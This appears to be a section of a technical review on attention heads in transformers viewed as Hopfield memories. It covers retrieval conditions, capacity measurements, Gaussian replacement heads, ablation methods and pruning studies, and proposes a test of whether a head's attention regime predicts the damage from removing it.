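The first token's key may be an exception to the crowding. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that this key has a different distribution from the others and acts as a bias. This doesn't show that the key meets the single-pattern condition, since a short key can have a small or negative Δ even if it is far from the others.

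Studies of other vectors in language models also find strong clustering. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that token representations often lie in a narrow cone, even when their content is unrelated. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) finds mostly positive cosines between input embeddings in almost all the models it examines. These results concern the vectors that enter the layers. They make well-separated keys less likely, but the keys still have to be measured because a head's key matrix can spread these vectors out or squeeze them closer together.

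### Learned values of β

Some transformers normalise queries and keys to length 1 and learn β during training. The lengths then don't affect how sharp attention is, so the learned β is easier to compare with theory. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) compares learned β with an older memory model by Pentti Kanerva.

Kanerva's model writes each pattern to all storage locations near the pattern's address, and a query reads from all locations near its own address. The more locations the two neighbourhoods share, the more weight the pattern gets. This overlap falls almost exponentially as the distance between query and pattern grows, so a softmax with a suitable β gives nearly the same weights.

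Bricken and Pehlevan calculated suitable values of β for three goals: storing as many patterns as possible, retrieving a pattern with the least interference from others, and tolerating the most noise in the query. They compared these with the values learned by heads in translation models trained on five tasks. The learned values were between 10 and 25, within the range of the calculated values.

This agreement only weakly supports the memory theory. For 64-dimensional binary patterns, the three goals require neighbourhoods with radii of 5, 11 and 15 bits, so the theoretical range of β is wide enough to include many moderate values. The calculations also assume random patterns, and Bricken and Pehlevan caution that learned patterns are far from random. Their results for GPT-2 are more approximate, because its heads don't learn β and the team had to infer effective values from the sizes of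 the query-key products.

The Hopfield condition can be applied to the same learned values of β, with M = 1. For a 30-token sentence, the largest cosine it allows between keys is 0.02 at β = 10 and 0.57 at β = 25. With 512 keys, the limits are −0.55 and 0.34. A head at the top of the learned range could therefore retrieve individual keys that are moderately similar, while a head at the bottom meets the condition only if its keys have almost no positive similarity, even in a short sentence. The comparison doesn't include the keys' actual cosines, so it can't show which heads retrieve individual keys.

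### Capacity measurements

Measured capacities also depend on what counts as successful retrieval. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) studies linear attention, which adds all key-value pairs into a single matrix instead of keeping each key. For random keys and values of length 1, the expected squared error after storing n pairs is (n − 1)/d_k. With d_k = 64, storing 17 pairs gives an expected squared error of 25% of the value's squared length.

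Theory predicts that capacity grows in proportion to d_k if the output has to reproduce a value accurately, and can grow almost as the square of d_k if the output only has to identify the right value among those stored. The measured exponents were 1.22 and 1.89, respectively. A memory can therefore hold too many items to reproduce one accurately but still identify it. These figures don't transfer directly to softmax heads, which keep their keys separate, but the distinction still applies, so a head may be useful even if its output isn't close to any single stored pattern.

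Härmä, Pietrasik and Wilbik (2024), in *Empirical Capacity Model for Self-Attention Neural Networks*, trained about 500 transformers on random sequences and found that the models memorised fewer sequences than theory allows. This result neither supports nor contradicts the theorem of Ramsauer and colleagues, because the memorised sequences are stored in the trained weights, while the Hopfield reading concerns keys that exist only for the current input.

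The effect of pattern similarity on a Hopfield network is more relevant. *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity* (2025) notes that most capacity analyses assume almost ideally separated patterns with independent features, and that real data remain under-explored. It generates patterns with controlled separation to isolate the effect of correlated features.

*Looking at the Performer from a Hopfield Point of View* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) shows a modern Hopfield network with β = 25 that retrieves an image from 6 stored images but fails with 24. If the images are normalised to length 1, going from 6 to 24 lowers the largest permitted cosine between the target and any other image from 0.69 to 0.59. This drop is small, so retrieval probably fails because some of the added images resemble the target.

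### Which conditions real heads meet

The other two regimes also have demanding conditions. Global averaging is guaranteed if every key lies within 1/√β of the mean key, which is 2.83 when d_k = 64. Adding the same vector to every key doesn't change this condition. If all keys have length 12, the mean key's squared length must be at least 94% of theirs. Variation in length makes the condition harder to meet. If key lengths average 12 and vary by 15%, as in GPT-2 small, a key two standard deviations longer than average is at least 3.6 from the mean key, beyond the 2.83 limit. A head can still average broadly without meeting the condition, because a short query gives all keys similar scores.

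For a group of ten similar keys among 512, again with β = 1/8 and length 12, the condition for a metastable state requires the group's centre to have a separation of at least about 173, however tight the group is. If all the other keys are orthogonal to the centre, its separation can't exceed 144, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the group looks like a clear example of a metastable state. At length 20, a group whose members are about 2.5 from their centre meets the condition if the outside keys have cosines below about 0.41 with the centre.

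| Condition | Evidence from trained heads | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keys of roughly equal length | Largest squared length about 1.5 times the average | Roughly met |
| Keys spread evenly over all dimensions | Eight directions explain 57% to 89% of the variation | Not met in the models tested |
| Query almost identical to its key | Query-key cosines mostly small | Not met in the heads tested |
| Large query gap | Follows from a mass count of 1 | Met for some queries |
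| Separation above the single-pattern threshold | Only indirect evidence, mostly unfavourable | Not tested directly |
| Conditions for metastable states and global averaging | No measurements of the required distances | Not tested directly |

None of these studies reports Δ for the keys of a trained head, although it is easy to compute. For each head and text, one multiplies the key matrix by its transpose, reads off each key's Δ and compares it with the threshold. For BERT at 512 tokens, the product is a single 512-by-512 matrix. Repeating the calculation after subtracting the mean key would show how much the result depends on the choice of origin.

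## Whether regime predicts the effect of removing a head

Ramsauer and colleagues suggest that a fixed averaging operation could replace BERT's class I heads, and that its class III heads in the last layers collect the information a task requires. Ablation can test both predictions.

### The Gaussian replacement head

The appendix of the same paper proposes a specific replacement for class I heads. The new head still averages value vectors, but its weights depend only on position. It places the N positions evenly between −1 and 1, so that position j has the coordinate s_j. For each query position i, it learns a centre μ_i and a width σ_i. The weight on key j is

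A_ij = (1/z_i) exp(−½((s_j − μ_i)/σ_i)²),

where z_i makes the weights for query i sum to 1. Training starts from random centres between −1 and 1 and random widths between 0.75 and 1.25, which gives very broad attention. With a centre of 0 and a width of 1, for example, the weight at either end of the text is still 61% of the weight in the middle. At N = 512, the mass count is about 445, well inside class I.

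At this length, the Gaussian head learns 2 × 512 = 1,024 numbers to set its attention weights. An ordinary BERT-base head uses query and key matrices with 768 × 64 entries each, or 98,304 in total, which is 96 times as many (the paper gives 95.5). The whole head shrinks by only about half, because its value and output matrices remain. Replacing all 12 heads in the first layer would remove about 1.2 million parameters, roughly 1% of the model, and avoid computing their query-key products.

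The appendix describes this design and counts its parameters but reports no accuracy or loss for a model that uses it, so the first prediction was only a proposal.

The design also doesn't correspond closely to class I. A Gaussian head with a very small width and a centre one position back attends to the previous token, which is class IV behaviour. Its weights have a single peak for each query, so it can't imitate a head that divides its attention between the first token and the most recent ones. The design requires the weights to depend on position and not on content, but they can be broad or narrow.

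### What different ablations remove

Researchers alter heads in at least four ways, and each removes something different:

- Zeroing the output removes everything the head contributes.
- Replacing the output with its mean over many texts removes whatever depends on the current text.
- Forcing uniform weights keeps the current values but removes all selection among them.
- Using average weights, calculated for each pair of positions over many texts, keeps selection by position but removes selection by content.

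A simple example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an attention sink has a value vector of zero and all other value vectors have length 1. Suppose the average cosine between two value vectors is 0.2 within a text, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone found in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.1 between texts. With many keys, the squared length of the mean value vector is 0.2 for one text and 0.1 over all texts. The table gives the expected squared change in the head's output.

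| What each query attends to | Zero output | Mean output | Uniform weights | Average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keys, evenly | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| One key, chosen by content | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | About 0.8 |
| The previous token | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A sink whose value is zero | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The global-averaging head in the first row gives every query the same output, the mean of the text's value vectors, so replacing its attention weights with uniform ones changes nothing. Zeroing the head removes that vector from every token, and later layers may rely on it to represent what the text is about. Removing a head can therefore harm the model even when replacing its weights with uniform ones does not.

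The sink in the last row gives the opposite result. Zeroing the head changes nothing, while forcing uniform weights adds a signal the model never had. The sink head would therefore rank as less important than the averaging head if outputs were zeroed, but more important if weights were made uniform.

For uniform weights, the expected change follows from a short calculation. Write each value as a common mean plus an independent deviation with expected squared length s². If the deviations are also independent of the weights p_i, the expected squared change in the output is

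s²(Σp_i² − 1/N).

The sum Σp_i² is the reciprocal of the participation ratio, so the participation ratio predicts the change directly, unlike the mass count. For example, two heads can both have a mass count of 257 out of 512 keys, which puts them in class I. Suppose the first attends evenly to 285 keys, while the second puts 80% of its weight on one key and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The expression in brackets is 0.0016 for the first head and 0.64 for the second, about 400 times as large. Uniform weights would be a good substitute for the first head but a bad one for the second.

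The effect of zeroing a head depends only on the output that is removed. Zeroing either of two heads with identical outputs therefore does the same damage, no matter how they distribute their attention. A head's regime can help predict this damage only if how broadly the head attends correlates with some property of its output, such as size or direction.

Zeroing a head also changes the inputs to later layers, and so changes where their heads attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) tested how much this matters by recording every head's attention weights in one run, then removing the chosen heads in a second run while keeping the other heads' weights at their recorded values. Plain zeroing gave similar results, so most of the effect in that study did not come from changed attention in later layers.

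Heads must be classified in the intact model, before any are removed. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured attention after setting entire heads' parameters to zero. At 70% sparsity, average attention entropy rose from 2.01 to about 3.5 nats, and the first token's share of the attention fell from 42% to between 10% and 15%, whether the heads were chosen by size or at random. A head whose query and key parameters are all zero gives every key the same score, so it looks like a perfect class I head even though it no longer does anything.

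### Pruning broad heads or narrow ones

Studies from before the Hopfield classification had already shown that many heads are dispensable. Michel and colleagues (2019) and Voita and colleagues (2019) both removed a large share of the heads from trained transformers with little loss. Voita and colleagues summarised their result in a title, *Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting, the Rest Can Be Pruned*. Michel and colleagues attached a switch m_h to each head's output A_h and ranked heads by the average size of the loss's derivative with respect to the switch,

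|∂L/∂m_h| = |A_h · ∂L/∂A_h|.

This importance score uses the output and the gradient but not the attention weights, so a broad head and a narrow head can receive the same score. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, treat this as a weakness. In a BERT model pruned by importance alone, they found that accuracy dropped sharply after a certain point, and that some of the heads removed at that point attended strongly to words that decided the answer. Their own score combines importance with concentration:

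score = λ × importance + (1 − λ) × (1 − entropy).

Choi and colleagues rescale both quantities from 0 to 1 across heads and prune the heads with the lowest combined scores, which favours keeping narrow heads. The combined score improved model quality by up to 15.2% over importance alone. That figure is a best case, partly because they tune λ for each task and pruning level. Values of λ near 1 almost reproduce the importance score, so a well-tuned mixture should rarely do worse than importance alone.

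*Sparse Growing Transformer* provides evidence for the opposite conclusion. In separate tests, Chen and colleagues masked the four consistently high-entropy heads of Qwen3-0.6B, the three consistently low-entropy heads, and each of four random sets of three or four heads. Another language model graded the answers.

| Task | Intact model | Four high-entropy heads masked | Three low-entropy heads masked | Random sets masked |
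|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 27.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 to 25.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 | 27.0 to 37.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.5 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 45.5 to 50.5 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 13.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 12.2 to 14.5 |
| Finding a marked item in a long text | 81.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 to 84.0 |

Masking four high-entropy heads out of 448 destroyed most of the model's mathematical ability. But three of the four are in the first layer, where any change affects the 27 layers that follow. The random sets were meant to match the layers of the high-entropy heads, yet they contain only one first-layer head between them. One random set includes the fourth high-entropy head, from layer 2. Masking that set lowered the MATH-500 score by only 3 points and left GSM8K unchanged, so most of the damage probably came from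 the three first-layer heads. The experiment can't separate the effect of high entropy from the effect of being in the first layer.

Even if breadth were the cause, the result wouldn't contradict Ramsauer and colleagues. They predicted that averaging could replace class I heads, not that a model could do without them. According to Chen and colleagues, the masked heads also spread their attention selectively over relevant tokens, so they may not belong to class I. Forcing uniform weights on these four heads would be a more direct test.

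Another experiment in the same paper compares heads within a layer, but it adds computation instead of removing it. Chen and colleagues trained versions of a 573-million-parameter model that applied two heads of one layer a second time, either the two broadest (highest entropy) or the two narrowest (lowest entropy). Perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, was 23.97 in the unmodified model. Repeating the broad heads lowered it slightly more than repeating the narrow ones in layer 2 (23.45 against 23.50) and layer 8 (23.49 against 23.51). The gap was larger in layer 16, the last layer (23.50 against 23.80). These are single training runs, so the two small gaps may be noise. The larger gap gives some support to the idea that broader heads near the output are useful, but high entropy is not the same as class III.

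Chen and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Choi and colleagues to the choice of task, describing the earlier tests as simple sentiment classification. Choi and colleagues also used CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, but this is still much simpler than competition mathematics. Other differences between the studies could matter just as much. Choi and colleagues pruned many heads from an encoder, starting from an importance score, while Chen and colleagues masked three or four heads in a decoder.

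### Replacing the weights instead of the head

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, ran the closest test of the replacement idea. They trained a decoder with 124 million parameters and 144 heads on texts of about 4,000 tokens. Halfway through training, they took the quarter of the heads whose attention weights varied least from text to text and fixed those weights at their averages over a sample of texts. They then continued training everything else, including the values of those heads. The final perplexity was 0.77% higher than with ordinary training.

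Like the Gaussian design, the compact pattern needs only two numbers per position. One raises or lowers the attention weight on a key position, and the other does the same for a distance between query and key. The weight is proportional to the exponential of their sum, so the pattern can combine a sink at the first token with higher weights on recent tokens.

The heads that Li and colleagues selected fit the first prediction well. They were mostly in the earlier layers and were broader than other heads in the same layers, with an average entropy of 0.84 of the maximum, compared with 0.68 for the others. Choosing the same number of heads in each layer at random nearly doubled the perplexity penalty, so knowing a head's layer is not enough to tell whether it is replaceable.

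However, selecting heads with low variance partly selects for breadth, because broad heads have low variance almost automatically. If a head always divides its weight evenly among m keys, the variance of its weights for any query is at most 1/m, even if it attends to completely different keys in every text. Li and colleagues found that, with layer and entropy held constant, variance still had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the immediate drop in performance from fixing a single head's weights. Two equally broad heads in the same layer can therefore differ in how much performance drops when their weights stop responding to the text.

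Li and colleagues also compare replacement with removal. Fixing the weights of half the heads raised perplexity by 2.5%, while removing the same heads raised it by 3.0%. Fixing the weights of randomly chosen heads raised it by 3.6%. The averages that low-variance heads compute are evidently useful, as the global-averaging head suggests. But low variance is not a good general guide to which heads to remove. In runs with a later intervention, pruning heads by an importance score like that of Michel and colleagues gave lower perplexity than fixing the weights of low-variance heads.

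Fixing heads during training does little harm in large part because the model keeps training afterward. Fixing a quarter of the heads between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised perplexity by about 0.7%, while fixing them after training had finished raised it by 8.2%. The exact pattern hardly mattered when training continued, since five different patterns, including one built from random positional preferences, raised perplexity by between 0.66% and 0.78%. An engineer who trained a model with Gaussian heads in the first layer could reasonably hope for a small loss in performance, but swapping them into a finished BERT would be riskier.

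### Redundancy between heads

If two heads supply the same information, removing either one may barely affect the model's performance, while removing both reduces it a lot. The effect of removing a single head therefore depends on the other heads as well as on that head's regime.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes heads that may be redundant in this way. Some heads of EuroLLM 1.7B, a language model that can translate, attend strongly to a word that should resolve an ambiguity, such as the gender of a pronoun. Raising a head's attention on that word to 0.99 did not improve accuracy. The paper concludes that selected heads were not crucial for resolving the ambiguity, based on tests that varied their attention from 0.01 to 0.99. It suggests this is because other heads attend to the same word. A narrow head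 that finds the right word can therefore look unimportant in an ablation.

Qiao tested a strong form of redundancy in small models with linear attention. If a model has H independent copies of a head and each fails with probability p, they all fail together with probability p^H. With one head, the error on a recall task was 0.403, so eight independent copies would have reduced it to about 0.0007. The measured error with eight heads was 0.246. The result was similar when the task was easy enough for a single head, where one memory update rule gave an error of 0.117 with one head and 0.080 with eight. Independent copies would have reduced that error to less than one in ten million.

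Qiao also varied the number of heads and their size separately. Total memory explained 98% of the variation in log error, while the number of heads alone explained about 20%. Qiao concludes that extra heads add capacity rather than spare copies.

This result doesn't rule out redundancy in large trained models. The prediction p^H assumes that the copies fail independently, but heads in one layer all read the same input and may fail together. The experiment also compared models trained with different numbers of heads, rather than removing heads from a trained model. A large language model with hundreds of heads may have more heads than it needs for a given task, even if a small model on a demanding recall task does not.

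Some heads make performance worse. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads of a CLIP vision transformer, one at a time, and measured how well the model matched images with text. Removing a single harmful head raised average recall by up to 1.2%, and removing all the individually harmful heads together raised it further. A study that records only the size of the change, not its direction, would count these heads as important.

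### Output size, task and retraining

Removing a head can do more damage when its output is larger. Choi and colleagues derive an upper limit on the increase in loss from pruning. The limit has two parts: the sum of the removed heads' importance scores, and a term that grows with the squared size of their outputs. Neither part includes the attention weights. Broad averaging tends to shrink a head's output because dissimilar values cancel, so a correlation between regime and damage could be due to output size alone.

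Output size matters less when a head keeps its values and only its adaptable attention weights are replaced with fixed ones. Li and colleagues found that how much this replacement changes the direction of the layer's combined output predicts the immediate harm of fixing one head better than output size or attention variance does. However, choosing heads by attention variance gave better models after further training.

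The task can change the ranking as well. In the masking experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, masking the same four heads lowered the model's score by 81% on competition mathematics but only 15% on finding an item in a long text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found that pruning redundant heads suppresses a model's verbatim recall of memorised text. Among the remaining heads, the rate of saturated attention, in which the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one key, fell by 30% to 33% on memorised text and by 7% to 23% on other text. The paper argues that its entropy results can't be due to the removal of low-entropy heads, because its pruning objective doesn't use entropy. But the pruning could still remove low-entropy heads disproportionately if they are redundant more often.

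Li and colleagues found that fixed attention helped on a task that might seem to need adaptable attention. They further trained already trained models to recall values paired with earlier keys, using 8 pairs, and tested them with 64. The model with fixed attention weights in a quarter of its heads was right 54% of the time, compared with 26% to 29% for the ordinary and pruned models. When the team lengthened the texts without adding pairs, pruned models did better. Heads that can't select keys by content may therefore still help a model that retrieves by content, perhaps by supplying averages for other heads to use.

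Retraining can change which pruning method preserves accuracy best. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) removed two, four, six or eight of the 12 heads in each block of a vision transformer. Without retraining, accuracy fell as more heads were removed, but more slowly when a circuit-based method chose the heads than when a gradient-based method did. After fine-tuning, accuracy largely recovered and was highest with the gradient-based method. Retraining also changes what the loss of accuracy measures, from how much the current model relies on a head to how hard that head is to replace.

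### A test on unseen heads

A convincing test would ask whether a head's class improves predictions of damage for heads that played no part in fitting the predictor, once layer and output size are known. It could proceed as follows:

1. Take several trained models of each type, and record every head's median mass count, participation ratio, layer and average output length on one set of texts. Measure the output after the output matrix, since this is the vector that reaches the rest of the model.
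2. On a second set of texts, alter one head at a time and record the change in loss, keeping its sign. Do this separately for zeroed outputs, mean outputs, uniform weights and average weights.
3. Fit a predictor of the change in loss from relative depth and output length alone, using some of the models.
4. Fit a second predictor that also includes the class, and compare the errors of the two on the models left out.
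5. Shuffle the classes among heads with similar depth and output length, and repeat the comparison many times. A real effect should exceed nearly all the gains from shuffled classes.

Holding out whole models matters because heads from one model share their inputs and training, so a random split within one BERT would put closely related heads on both sides. One model also provides little statistical power: even if its 144 heads were independent, the test would have 80% power only for correlations of about 0.23 or more. The measurements require no training and only 576 evaluations per BERT-base model, one per head for each of the four kinds of ablation.

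Two extensions would address the remaining confounders. Removing heads in pairs would reveal redundancy, because removing two heads that can compensate for each other does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. Repeating the measurements on several tasks, and after brief fine-tuning, would show how well the predictions generalize.

If the class helps predict the damage from replacing a head's attention weights with uniform ones, it identifies heads that averaging can replace, as Ramsauer and colleagues suggested. The participation ratio should identify these heads better, so the test needs to include both measures. If the class also helps predict the damage from zeroing a head, it indicates how much that head matters. The test of the second prediction should focus on the last layers, where zeroing class III heads should do more damage than zeroing other heads with outputs of similar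 size.

No published study appears to have run this test with the Hopfield classes. Li and colleagues come closest, because they altered single heads and controlled for layer and entropy. But they tested whether variance adds information beyond entropy, whereas this question requires testing whether entropy adds information beyond layer and output size. They also measured how much performance fell when they fixed a head's weights, not when they removed the head, and they reported a correlation instead of predictions for unseen heads.
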